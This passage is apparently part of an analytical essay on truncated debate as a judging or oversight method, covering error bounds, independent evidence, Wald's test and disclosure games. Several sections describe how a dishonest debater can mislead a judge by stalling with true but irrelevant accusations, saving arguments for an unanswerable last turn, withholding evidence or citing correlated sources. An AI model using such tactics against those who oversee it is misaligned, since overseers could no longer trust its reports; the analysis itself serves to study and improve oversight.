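Surveys don't fit the assumption well, even though the average settles down as replies come in. The hundredth reply can change the average so far by at most 1/100, and the thousandth by at most 1/1,000, but these are the 1/*i* weights from the table, which give no bound. If 60 of the first 100 people say yes, the next 100 replies can still take the average down to 0.3 if they are all no, or up to 0.8 if they are all yes. Pollsters can stop early because they choose people at random, which makes such a run very unlikely.

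Debaters choose replies that support their side, so the judge doesn't see a random sample. Suppose 700 of 1,000 people said yes, and the judge starts out thinking that each reply is equally likely to be yes or no. After five rounds, the judge has seen five yeses and five noes and still estimates the share of yeses at 0.5, which is off by 0.2. The average of ten replies drawn at random would typically be off by about 0.14.

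More replies don't necessarily correct a biased sample, even when the bias is unintentional. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, examined a survey that recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week. The survey overestimated the share of vaccinated American adults by 17 percentage points in May 2021, and in April it was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people. A panel with about 1,000 replies per survey did much better because the company running it had recruited members from a list of postal addresses.

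A single document may decide a legal case. Suppose a lender and a borrower dispute a debt, and one of a hundred documents may be a signed release that cancels it. The judge thinks there is an even chance that a release exists, but has no idea which document it would be. Any of the documents could decide the case, so each has an importance of 1, and after five rounds the bound is still too high to be useful. The error can be small even when the bound is high. If there is a release, the borrower shows it in the first round, and the error is zero. If there isn't one, the lender can show the judge five ordinary documents, and the judge's belief in a release drops only from 0.5 to 0.49.

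If everyone knows that only the last letter in the file could contain a release, that letter has an importance of 1 and every other document has an importance of 0. One round is then enough to settle the case, whichever side is right. The bound depends on whether people know where the decisive document would be, not on whether one exists.

Moral questions can be worse, because a new consideration may change what all the earlier ones imply. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, describes someone deciding whether to vote. Voting helps the better candidate win, but one vote almost never decides an election. Yet an election affects millions of people, so even a tiny chance of deciding it is worth a trip to the polls. But if the election is close, about half the voters disagree about who is better, so perhaps nobody can tell. Bostrom calls such a sequence a deliberation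 ladder, and sees no reason to think it ends where people get too tired to continue.

A judge who keeps changing direction can still get closer to a final answer, for example if successive considerations change the judge's belief by +0.4, −0.2, +0.1 and so on. On Bostrom's ladder, each consideration overturns the whole conclusion, and the fifth can be as important as the first. Bostrom suspects that this happens less with ordinary personal goals, such as health or a good career, because billions of people have pursued them and seen what worked. If that's right, the assumption of declining importance is safer on questions where people already have a lot of experience than on new ones.

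### Who knows the ranking

The bound assumes that the debaters and the judge both know the ranking. The debaters need it to choose which features to reveal, and the judge needs it to work out what those features imply.

Suppose twenty features have importances ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. A debater who doesn't know the ranking and picks five at random leaves three quarters of the total importance unrevealed on average, compared with about 1/32 for a debater who knows the ranking and picks the top five.

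If the debaters know the ranking and the judge doesn't, the judge can see every fact and still be wrong. Suppose two features determine the answer, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The heavier one has the value 1 and the lighter one has the value 0, so the right answer is 0.9. After one round, the judge has seen both features but can't tell which is heavier, so the judge averages the two possible answers, 0.9 and 0.1, and answers 0.5. The error is 0.4, and there are no more features to reveal.

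The debaters could also argue about the weights. If the judge can check a weight as easily as a feature, this only makes the debate longer. A side now needs two arguments for each feature, one for the feature and one for its weight, so five rounds become ten. But if the judge can't check the weights, the ranking itself becomes part of the dispute. Each side will insist that the facts in its favour are the important ones, and the judge will have no way to choose between them. A debater could use a builder's invoices to show how much door handles cost, but it is much less clear what would prove that one moral consideration counts nine times as much as another.

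It is also hard to work out the ranking from the question itself. Kritzer and colleagues take their weights as given. They point out that a rival definition from statistics, which derives importance from the particular function, requires a breakdown of the function that nobody can compute in general. For a debate, the designer would have to know how the answer changes across many possible worlds, and someone who knew that might not need the debate.

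A designer can also guess the rate wrong. If the importances fall like 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) but the designer assumes that they halve each time, the designer will promise an error of at most 0.03 after five rounds, when the smallest bound that anyone can guarantee is 0.17. The first feature has an importance of ½ under both assumptions, and most of the difference comes from features that the debate never reached.

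## Arguments that count as independent evidence

People rarely know in advance how much each argument could matter. They usually list the points for and against, judge how strong each one is, and see which side weighs more. This method is correct if the points are independent evidence, and Kovařík and Carey analyse truncated debates in that case. The best strategy is simple, but the error of a short debate can still be close to 1, because one side may have many weak arguments that it never gets to make.

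### What independence means

In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good uses the example of a die that is either fair or loaded to land on six a third of the time instead of a sixth. Someone who knows which die it is learns nothing about the next roll from the previous one. The rolls are conditionally independent, which means that once the true answer is fixed, learning some of the features doesn't change the probabilities of the others.

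The rolls are connected for someone who doesn't know whether the die is loaded. If they think it is equally likely to be loaded or not, the chance of a six is 25 percent. Rolling a six makes it more likely that the die is loaded, which raises the chance of another six to 28 percent. The model allows this connection because it comes entirely from not knowing the answer to the question under debate.

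The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by a factor, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A six has a factor of (1/3)/(1/6) = 2 in favour of the loaded die, and any other number has a factor of (2/3)/(5/6) = 0.8. For several rolls, the rule needs the probability of all of them together under each hypothesis. Independence turns that joint probability into a product, so the factors multiply:

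final odds = prior odds × factor₁ × factor₂ × …

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

final log-odds = prior log-odds + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + …

Here *e*ᵢ is the logarithm of the factor for argument *i*. It is positive if the argument supports the claim and negative if the argument counts against the claim. Its size is the argument's evidence strength. With natural logarithms, a six adds 0.69 to the log-odds and any other number subtracts 0.22. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50 percent, +1 to 73 percent, +2 to 88 percent and +3 to 95 percent.

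Alan Turing added up evidence this way while breaking codes in the Second World War. According to *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979), he measured it in decibans, and a deciban or half a deciban is about the smallest change human intuition can notice. One deciban is a strength of 0.23, so a single roll other than six is barely noticeable evidence.

In Kovařík and Carey's version of the debate, the question is how likely the claim is, given every feature of the world. The true answer is therefore a probability, and it can favor the wrong conclusion. If a fair die happens to land on six 20 times in 60 rolls, someone who has seen all the rolls should be 99 percent sure that it is loaded, so the true answer in this model is 0.99. Debate error here measures how far the judge's answer is from that of a person who has heard everything.

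### Three piles of arguments

In any given world, each feature supports the claim, counts against it, or is irrelevant. One debater draws from the features that support the claim, and the other draws from those that count against it. A debater who runs out of these features says something irrelevant.

The judge adds up the weights of the arguments, so each argument shifts the total by the same amount regardless of what else the judge has heard. A debater can't weaken an opposing argument or gain by waiting to hear the opponent, so in a debate of *N* rounds each side does best by making its *N* strongest arguments. The total is then the same whoever speaks first, and the two final beliefs *L* and *H* are equal.

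This gives Kovařík and Carey's Corollary 12. If there is a limit to how strong a single argument can be, the debaters have only one best answer, the probability whose log-odds are

prior log-odds + the *N* strongest arguments for − the *N* strongest arguments against.

Since speaking last brings no advantage here, the warning sign from the lamp debate never appears, even if the verdict is badly wrong.

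The error depends on each side's reserve, the total strength of the arguments it hasn't made yet. Someone who has heard everything adds all the arguments for and subtracts all the arguments against. The judge does the same with the *N* strongest on each side. Subtracting one sum from the other leaves

true log-odds − judge's log-odds = reserve for − reserve against.

The judge's belief is exactly right if the two sides have equal reserves of unpresented evidence, however large, and wrong if one side's reserve is larger.

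Suppose the judge starts at even odds. The side arguing for the claim has three arguments, with strengths of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. The side arguing against it has one argument with a strength of 1.2 and twenty with a strength of 0.5 each.

| Rounds | Log-odds | Judge's belief | Reserve for | Reserve against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 4.5 | 11.2 |
| 1 | +0.8 | 69% | 2.5 | 10.0 |
| 2 | +1.8 | 86% | 1.0 | 9.5 |
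| 3 | +2.3 | 91% | 0 | 9.0 |
| 8 | −0.2 | 45% | 0 | 6.5 |
| 21 | −6.7 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

After three rounds, the judge has heard arguments worth 4.5 in log-odds for the claim and 2.2 against it, and puts the probability that it is true at 91 percent. With all the arguments, the log-odds are 4.5 − 11.2 = −6.7, so the claim is almost certainly false. Each of the first three rounds makes the judge's belief less accurate, and the belief doesn't fall below 50 percent until round eight.

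The debate favours the side whose evidence comes in a few large pieces. The side arguing against the claim has made no mistake, but its case consists of many small points, and it can't present enough of them in three rounds.

How much a gap in log-odds matters depends on where it falls. A gap of 9 is the difference between near certainty and 95 percent if it runs from +12 to +3, but between 99 percent and 1 percent if it runs from +4.5 to −4.5. A gap of *g* always produces the largest error when it is centred on even odds, where the error is (*e*^(*g*/2) − 1)/(*e*^(*g*/2) + 1) and *e* is the base of natural logarithms. That is 0.24 for a gap of 1 and 0.02 for a gap of 0.1. To guarantee an error below 0.01 without knowing where the judge's belief will end up, the two reserves must be within 0.04 of each other, which is much less than the strength of one roll of the die.

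Kovařík and Carey also allow one side to have endless evidence. If the side against the claim had unlimited arguments of 0.5, the true answer would be exactly 0, but the judge's answer would still be 91 percent after three rounds. They rule out endless evidence on both sides, because the true log-odds would then be one infinite sum minus another.

If a side runs out of arguments and has nothing irrelevant to say, it has to reveal the weakest evidence against its own case. According to a footnote in the paper, the reserve becomes negative at this point, but by the paper's definition it becomes positive again. The formula for the gap is correct either way.

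### Stopping once the verdict is settled

If both sides make their strongest arguments first, a judge can sometimes tell who will win before the last round. Each side's remaining arguments can be no stronger than its latest one, so after *n* of *N* rounds, a side can add at most the strength of its latest argument times the *N* − *n* rounds left. Once the losing side can't add enough to move the judge's belief past the midpoint between the two answers, the rest of the debate won't change the verdict.

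Suppose that in the example the designer assigns one debater "yes" and the other "no", so the midpoint is a belief of 50 percent, or log-odds of 0. In a debate of three rounds:

- After round one, the log-odds are +0.8. The "no" side's latest argument had a strength of 1.2, and it has two turns left. As far as the judge can tell, it might still subtract 2.4, so the debate goes on.
- After round two, the log-odds are +1.8. The "no" side's latest argument had a strength of 0.5, and it has one turn left. Even if the "yes" side adds nothing more, the log-odds can't fall below +1.3, so "yes" has won.

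Stopping after round two gives the same wrong verdict as stopping after round three, but one round sooner. The rule doesn't reveal the error because it only compares the current total with the turns left in this debate. The same two rounds also settle a four-round or five-round debate about this question, but not an eight-round debate, where "no" wins.

The rule also depends on the order of the arguments. The sum is the same in any order, so a debater who expects to use all *N* turns has no reason to start with the strongest argument. If the "no" side opened with two arguments of 0.5 and held back one of 5.0, the judge would stop the debate just before hearing the argument that would have reversed the decision. A debater who knows that the judge may stop early therefore has a reason to use the strongest argument first, although there are other motives for holding arguments back.

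### How much the missing arguments could add

To say something about the truth, the judge needs to know how many arguments there are in total. Suppose at most *K* features matter. After *N* rounds, the debaters have revealed 2*N* of them, and each of the remaining *K* − 2*N* is at most as strong as the latest argument from its side. In the worst case, all of them favour the same side. Kovařík and Carey conclude that the true log-odds are within

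(*K* − 2*N*) × the larger of the two latest strengths

of the judge's log-odds. In the example, *K* is 24. After three rounds, 18 arguments are missing and the larger of the latest strengths is 1.0, so the bound is 18. The actual gap is 9.

The judge can do better by treating the sides separately. The latest argument against the claim had a strength of only 0.5, so 18 more like it could subtract at most 9 from the log-odds. The true log-odds are therefore no lower than 2.3 − 9 = −6.7, which is their actual value. They could also be as high as +20.3, if all the missing arguments were for the claim and had a strength of 1.0. This puts the probability between 0.1 percent and near certainty, a correct range but too wide to help the judge much.

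The published bound fails once a side runs out of relevant arguments. In round four, the "yes" side says something irrelevant and the "no" side makes another argument of 0.5. The formula now gives a maximum gap of (24 − 8) × 0.5 = 8, but the actual gap is 8.5. The formula counts the irrelevant remark as one of the 24 features, although 17 are still missing. Counting only the relevant arguments gives 17 × 0.5 = 8.5, which matches the actual gap.

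Even with independent evidence, we can put a small bound on the error only if we know that few arguments are left or that they are very weak. *K* is known in a debate about a fixed set of 60 rolls, but when the question is whether to trust a witness or buy a car, nobody can say how many small points the other side might still have.

### Wald's test and evidence that nobody chose

Statisticians have a well-known method for stopping early with independent evidence. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945), the observer adds up log-odds as the data arrive and stops when the total crosses an upper or lower threshold. *Testing Optimality of Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) gives the standard formulas for the thresholds. If the observer accepts a 5 percent chance of error whichever hypothesis is true, the thresholds are ±log(0.95/0.05), or about ±2.94. No other method with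 the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, as *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) explains.

Telling Good's two dice apart with these thresholds takes between 30 and 40 rolls on average, provided the observer takes the rolls as they come. Suppose instead that someone has already rolled the die 60 times and two debaters choose which rolls to reveal. A fair die typically gives ten sixes, so after ten rounds one side has revealed ten sixes and the other has revealed ten non-sixes. A judge who treats these as independent rolls gets log-odds of 6.9 − 2.2 = +4.7 and is 99 percent sure that the die is loaded. A loaded die typically gives twenty sixes, but after ten rounds the debaters have again revealed ten sixes and ten non-sixes. The judge is 99 percent sure that the die is loaded in both cases,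 although the two debates are identical and so can't help anyone tell the dice apart.

Random rolls of a fair die can't often produce strong evidence that the die is loaded because, as Turing noticed, the average factor in favour of a false claim is exactly 1. Each roll of a fair die has a one-in-six chance of doubling the odds that it is loaded and a five-in-six chance of multiplying them by 0.8, and (1/6) × 2 + (5/6) × 0.8 = 1. An average of 1 means that a factor of 110 or more can occur at most once in 110 times. But the debate produces a factor of 110 whenever a fair die gives at least ten sixes in 60 rolls, which happens more than half the time.

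A judge who used Wald's thresholds for a debate would make the same kind of mistake. For a 10 percent chance of error, the thresholds are ±2.2. In the example with 24 arguments, the total passes +2.2 after the third round, so the judge would stop and say "yes", expecting to be right at least 90 percent of the time. The thresholds limit the error to 10 percent only if the arguments already heard are representative of those that remain.

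Economists have studied a related situation in which only one side supplies evidence. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) describe an informer who pays for research step by step to persuade an evaluator to approve something. Their benchmark is Wald's solution, which is what a single statistician would do with both parties' interests in mind. They compare it with the outcomes when the informer and the evaluator have different powers to commit themselves.

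### Evidence that isn't independent

Wald's test also requires independent evidence. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) notes that when the evidence is not independent, a test with two thresholds is generally no longer the best. In a debate, the effect depends on how the arguments are connected.

A judge can always correctly add the strengths of arguments if he or she measures each one in light of everything already said, so that the second argument counts for whatever it adds to the first. If the arguments are independent, the judge can instead give each one a fixed strength. Without independence, an argument can be strong in one debate and worthless in another.

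Suppose two witnesses both say that the suspect was at the scene, and each would say so with a probability of 80 percent if it were true and 20 percent if it weren't. If the witnesses are independent, each statement multiplies the odds by 4, so even odds become 16 to 1, or 94 percent. If both are repeating what one neighbour told them, the second statement adds no evidence, and the odds should be 4 to 1, or 80 percent. If five people repeat the neighbour's story, a judge who treats them as independent would reach odds of 1,024 to 1. A debater who can find enough people to repeat the same story can therefore give such a judge a seemingly strong argument in every round.

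The opponent can reply that the witnesses share a source. This reply isn't evidence about where the suspect was, so it would count as irrelevant in the independent model. It matters only because it weakens another argument, and arguments like this make the speaking order important again. Suppose the debate has one round, the "yes" side has two witnesses, each with a strength of 2.0, and the "no" side can discredit each of them with a different fact. If "yes" speaks first, "no" discredits the witness "yes" used, and the judge stays at 50 percent. If "no" speaks first, it has to guess which witness "yes" will use. "Yes" then uses the other one, and the judge's belief rises to 88 percent.

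Repeated studies with the same flaw are harder to handle, because the judge may not know that there is a flaw. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, imagine a laboratory test for whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. The test is positive for 70 percent of British pots and 30 percent of Italian ones. But 1 percent of all pots contain an additive that makes the test positive 90 percent of the time, wherever the pot came from. If every test on one pot is positive, the probability that the pot is British is:

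| Positive tests in a row | If the judge ignores the additive | If the judge allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 95.4% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 90% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 62% |

The first five positive tests support a British origin. From the sixth onwards, each new positive slightly lowers the probability of a British origin, because an unbroken series of positives is more typical of a contaminated pot than of a British one. In a debate before a judge who allows for the additive, the "British" side should reveal five positive tests and stop, because a sixth would help the other side. Gunn and colleagues find the same effect when eyewitnesses identify a suspect in a police line-up. If 1 percent of line-ups are biased against the suspect and the initial probability of guilt is 50 percent, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95 percent.

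AI models often share flaws too, so a debater who cites several models that agree may be offering little more than one piece of evidence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes as

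*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With *k* = 9 and *φ* = 0.391, this comes to 2.2, and no number of similar models would get it above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99 percent for independent votes. On the log-odds scale, that is 2.3 instead of 9.2. The nine included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, so the correlation may be different today.

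The judge may also share the flaw. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Shared flaws are also hard to detect from the answers alone. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) looks for cases where several models contradict themselves on the same point, since a model that accepts both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them. But this method can't detect a shared error if the models are all wrong in the same consistent way, because they don't contradict themselves.

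Pros and cons can also interact. Kovařík and Carey suggest that independence is often a reasonable approximation when someone is choosing a car. But suppose the car has rear-wheel drive and the buyer has a steep driveway that ices over in winter. Either fact alone is a minor drawback, with a strength of perhaps 0.2 against buying. Together they mean the buyer can't drive the car home for part of the year, which might have a strength of 3.0. A judge who starts from even odds and adds the two facts separately ends up 40 percent in favour of buying, when the right figure is 5 percent. A debater who ranks the arguments by their individual strengths might leave both out.

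The debater can fix this by presenting the two facts as one argument, that the car won't get up the driveway. Similarly, the judge can treat everyone who heard the neighbour's story as one witness. Grouping connected facts makes the groups independent of each other again, but it also makes each argument bigger, and the judge has to be able to check a whole group in one turn. The debaters may also disagree about the grouping, because splitting a group can double its apparent strength.

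The additive rule can fail when a question has more than two possible answers, even if the evidence is independent once the exact answer is known. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl are equally likely to have committed a burglary. Each of two clues had a 50 percent chance of turning up if Ann did it, 90 percent if Bob did it and 10 percent if Carl did it. Either clue alone leaves the probability that Ann did it at one third, because Bob and Carl average out to the same 50 percent. Both clues together reduce it to 23 percent, because they fit Bob much better than anyone else. In a debate about whether Ann is guilty, two arguments that are irrelevant separately can therefore be evidence of her innocence when combined.

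"Not Ann" covers two possibilities. If Ann is innocent, finding one clue points to Bob and makes the other clue more likely, so the clues are no longer independent. Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, proved that if there are at least three possible answers, and the evidence is independent both when each answer is true and when it is false, then at most one piece of evidence can change the probability of any particular answer. Under those assumptions, several arguments could not all bear on Ann's guilt. Johnson recommends assuming only that the evidence is independent given each specific answer. The judge can then compare the suspects in pairs, and each clue adds log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, to the log-odds of Bob against Ann.

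## Why debaters hold arguments back and what silence tells the judge

When evidence is independent, each side makes its strongest arguments and leaves out only those it has no time for. When it isn't, debaters also hold arguments back for other reasons, and what a judge can conclude from their silence depends on the reason.

### Five reasons to leave an argument out

Suppose a clinic has received a shipment of vaccine, and two debaters disagree about whether it is fit to use. A debater might leave out an argument because:

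1. The debate ends first. The side that wants to reject the shipment may have twenty small complaints and only three turns.
2. The argument would help the opponent. The debater who says the vaccine is fit won't volunteer that the refrigerator lost power on Tuesday.
3. The argument works better when nobody can reply. The other debater may save the power cut for the last turn, when there is no time left to explain that a nurse had already moved the boxes.
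4. The turn is better spent stalling. A complaint that takes three turns to answer can do more for a debater than a stronger argument.
5. The argument would make the others look weaker. Two good laboratory results may impress the judge less if the debater adds that the driver seemed careful.

A judge learns little from a debater's silence if the debater has run out of turns, but much more if the debater has turns left and uses them on something irrelevant. A weak argument can hurt its own side only if the judge does something like averaging, because a judge who adds up evidence always gives a weak argument some credit.

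### An unlikely problem and its equally unlikely fix

Kovařík and Carey show how stalling works by adding a complication to an ordinary question. Suppose the vaccine has to pass three tests. It also has to have escaped any power cut, so if the refrigerator lost power (the problem), someone must have moved the boxes beforehand (the fix). If *f* is the answer to the original question, the new answer is

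*f*′ = *f* × *S*(*x*, *y*),

where *x* is 1 if the power failed and *y* is 1 if someone had moved the boxes. *S* is 0 if *x* is 1 and *y* isn't, and 1 in every other case.

If the problem and the fix each have a 1 percent chance, *S* is 1 with a probability of 1 − 0.01 × 0.99, or about 99 percent, so the judge gives refrigeration little thought at first. Then a debater reveals the power cut. The judge's belief that the vaccine is fit falls to a hundredth of what it would otherwise be, and stays there until the honest debater uses a turn to reveal that a nurse had moved the boxes. After this exchange, the judge knows no more about the three tests, and the honest debater has one turn fewer.

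The dishonest debater can repeat this with other pairs of problems and fixes. For example, the delivery van may have been in a collision, but the boxes were in a padded crate. With *d* such pairs, the honest debater loses *d* turns. Answering in advance doesn't help, because mentioning the crate before anyone mentions the collision also takes a turn.

One accusation can also require several replies. If the shipment had four boxes and each has its own record, the honest debater has to show all four records before the judge's belief recovers. If each of *d* accusations needs *k* replies, answering them all takes *dk* turns.

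For example, in a six-round debate about a vaccine that is fit to use, the judge gives each of the three tests an even chance of having gone well, so the starting belief that the vaccine is fit is 0.125. The judge ignores possible problems until someone raises them.

| Possible accusations | Final belief if each needs one reply | Final belief if each needs two replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
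| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | about 0 |
| 5 | 0.25 | about 0 |
| 6 | 0.125 | about 0 |

The honest debater has six turns and needs three of them for the tests, which leaves three for replies. Each reply beyond those three takes the place of a test result and halves the judge's final belief. Four accusations that need two replies each would require eight turns, so the honest debater couldn't finish answering them even without presenting any tests.

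When each accusation needs one reply, both sides lose the same number of turns. A dishonest debater who would otherwise have made an irrelevant remark loses nothing by making an accusation instead, but a debater with real arguments gives up the chance to make one. If each accusation needs several replies, stalling can be worthwhile even for a debater with real arguments.

The judge has good reason to take the accusation seriously, because at these odds 99 of every 100 shipments that went through a power cut were still in the refrigerator. Only one shipment in 10,000 has a power cut and is moved in time, so a judge with accurate expectations will rarely see this kind of stalling. It becomes common if the judge's expectations are wrong. For example, if nurses nearly always move the boxes in time and the judge doesn't know this, almost every power cut gives a debater a chance to stall.

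Kovařík and Carey mention two possible countermeasures. The designer could test whether the debate has improved the judge's performance on an exam about the subject, or hold a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly. They warn that the second debate may be harder to judge than the first. In the vaccine example, the accusation is true and relevant, and it is unfair only because the debater who raises it already knows the answer.

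### Saving an argument for the end

Kovařík and Carey point out that a debater who is certain the opponent can't respond can also make much bolder claims. They don't see this unfairness as a direct problem, because the designer can choose the speaking order at random or let both sides speak at once. A random order is fair to the debaters, but it doesn't help a judge who has just heard about the power cut and will never hear about the nurse. In the debate about the lamp with six switches, the last speaker could choose the verdict.

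If the strengths of arguments add up and everyone knows when the debate will end, the order of a side's arguments makes no difference. This changes if the debate may stop after any round and the debaters don't know which. Suppose one side has arguments with strengths of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0:

| Order | Total if the debate stops after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
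| 1.5, 2.0, 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The top row is at least as high as the others in every column. This always happens because any order can be turned into strongest-first by repeatedly swapping a weaker argument with a stronger one that comes right after it, and no such swap lowers the total at any stopping point. Each swap raises the total by the difference in the two arguments' strengths if the debate stops between them, and leaves it unchanged if the debate stops anywhere else.

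The debater therefore doesn't need to know how likely each stopping point is. This also gives debaters a reason to behave as Kovařík and Carey's rule for stopping early assumes. But the proof works only if the stopping time doesn't depend on what the debaters say.

It also requires that strengths add up, which they don't if a reply can weaken an argument. Suppose an accusation has a strength of 2.0 until the opponent answers it in the next round, and 0.5 afterwards. If everyone knows that the debate has five rounds, the last speaker saves the accusation for round five and gets the full 2.0. But if the debate is equally likely to stop after any of the five rounds, an accusation in round one is worth 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 on average. In round three it is worth 0.6, and in round five only 0.4, because four out of five debates end before then.

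So a random end can also discourage surprises, as long as later rounds are no more likely to be the last than earlier ones. If the debate runs the full five rounds 90 percent of the time, waiting until round five is worth 1.8, and the debater will wait. But spreading the stopping points more evenly makes more debates end very early. With an equal chance of stopping at each of the five rounds, two debates in five stop before the honest debater can present three test results.

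Another option is to forbid new arguments in the last turn, as many student debating competitions do. Suppose a debate has six rounds, and there are seven possible accusations about the vaccine, each needing one reply. If the honest debater speaks first in each round, the opponent can end the debate with an unanswered accusation, and the judge's belief ends close to zero. If the honest debater speaks last, the judge's belief ends at 0.125, because the honest debater uses all six turns to reply.

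If neither side may raise anything new in its last turn, but may still answer the other side, the opponent can make only five accusations. The honest debater answers all five and has one turn left for a test result, so the judge's belief ends at 0.25 whoever speaks first.

This rule has drawbacks. If a correct proof has six steps and the debate has six rounds, the high side can no longer show the last step. It is also hard to say what counts as new. The record showing that the nurse moved the boxes is a new fact, and a judge who excluded it would make the problem worse. In the lamp debate, revealing another switch both answers the previous speaker and adds a new fact. Even a well-designed ban doesn't help against an accusation made just before the closing turn that takes four replies to answer.

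### What a suspicious judge can conclude

Economists have studied listeners who are more suspicious than the judge in a feature debate. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and wants to sell as much of it as possible. He may withhold data or be vague, but he can't lie. The buyer knows what the salesman wants and can tell when he is withholding something.

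Suppose the product has a quality score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. If buyers took silence to mean an average score of 50, every salesman with a score above 50 would reveal it. Silence would then mean a score below 50, or 25 on average, so everyone above 25 would reveal theirs. The same reasoning repeats until silence means a score of zero. Economists call this unravelling. Vagueness doesn't help the salesman either, because if he says that the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer assumes that it only just meets it.

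Milgrom proves that in equilibrium a salesman tells a buyer everything relevant to the purchase. He excludes equilibria in which the buyer decides in advance to ignore whatever the salesman shows, because a buyer has no reason to ignore precise and relevant data.

He then limits the buyer to *k* of the *N* pieces of data, which is much closer to a truncated debate. The salesman cannot disclose everything, so he shows the *k* best items. The buyer infers that no unseen item is better than the weakest one shown. If the salesman shows fewer than *k* items, the buyer assumes the worst about everything unseen, so the salesman gains nothing by stopping early.

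For example, suppose a car has ten inspection scores, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 regardless of the others, and the buyer wants to know their average. The seller can show only three scores and picks the three highest, which are 90, 80 and 70. A naive buyer assumes the other seven average 50 and estimates (240 + 350)/10 = 59. A suspicious buyer knows the other seven are below 70, so assumes they average 35 and estimates (240 + 245)/10 = 48.5. Over many such cars, the naive buyer's estimate is about 9.5 points too high, and the suspicious buyer's is right on average.

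An opponent makes the estimate more precise. Suppose a rival seller shows the three worst scores, 10, 40 and 50. The four unseen scores must then lie between 50 and 70. The suspicious buyer assumes they average 60 and estimates 58, which can't be off by more than 4 points. A naive buyer who has seen the same six scores estimates 54 and can be off by as much as 8.

A judge can also learn from an irrelevant remark that a debater has run out of arguments. In the earlier example with 24 independent arguments, this happens to the "yes" side in round four, when the judge's log-odds are +1.8, a probability of 86 percent. A judge who realises this knows that every argument not yet made counts against the claim, so the true probability is at most 86 percent and could be as low as 0.1 percent. A round earlier, the judge couldn't rule out that the claim was almost certainly true.

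A debater who expects the judge to treat silence as a sign of having no arguments will try to avoid falling silent. The debater can split one argument into two weaker ones, or stall by saying something that resembles an argument. For example, an accusation about a power cut looks much more like a real argument than a remark about the weather.

Suspicion also helps the judge in the lamp debate. A naive judge learns nothing from a five-round debate about six fair switches. A judge who knows there are six could announce that a side loses if it wastes a turn while any switch is still hidden. Both sides would then have to reveal switches, and all six would be visible after three rounds.

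In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) ask whether competition between the parties can replace this kind of suspicion. A sophisticated listener who knows the relevant variables and what the parties want may not need competition. For a naive or badly informed listener, competition isn't enough in general, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

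Debaters in a zero-sum game have completely opposed interests, and with enough turns, a feature debate works even if the judge is naive. When turns are limited, it again helps for the judge to be suspicious of what debaters leave out. If all four people in the survey said yes, a naive judge needs four rounds to find out, but a suspicious judge needs only one, because the debater arguing for the low answer had a turn and didn't reveal a no.

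People often aren't this suspicious. Montero and Sheth (2019) write in *Naivety about hidden information* that earlier research found people too trusting about what sellers leave out, which is why sellers don't disclose everything in practice.

Adding speakers doesn't always help the judge. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing evidence is costly, each speaker may disclose less because others are disclosing too, and the listener can end up worse off than with fewer speakers. A designer who penalized debaters for every argument, to keep debates short, might cause this problem.

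### When a debater may have nothing to say

Unravelling requires the buyer to know that the salesman has the data. Milgrom calls this assumption extreme, because it means that the buyer can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests a more realistic model, in which the amount of data varies and nobody can check how much there is, but leaves others to develop it.

Even a small chance that the seller has no data changes the result. Suppose quality is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, but the seller has an inspection report only 80 percent of the time. A seller with a bad report can now pretend not to have one. If sellers hide every score below *t*, the average quality of silent sellers is a weighted average of 50, for those without a report, and *t*/2, for those hiding one. In equilibrium, this average must equal *t*, which happens when *t* is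 about 31, because a seller whose score is exactly *t* must be indifferent between showing and hiding it.

| Chance that the seller has a report | Scores the seller hides | Buyer's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none above 0 | 0 |
| 95% | below 18 | 18 |
| 80% | below 31 | 31 |
| 50% | below 41 | 41 |

With a 5 percent chance that silence is innocent, almost a fifth of the possible scores stay hidden.

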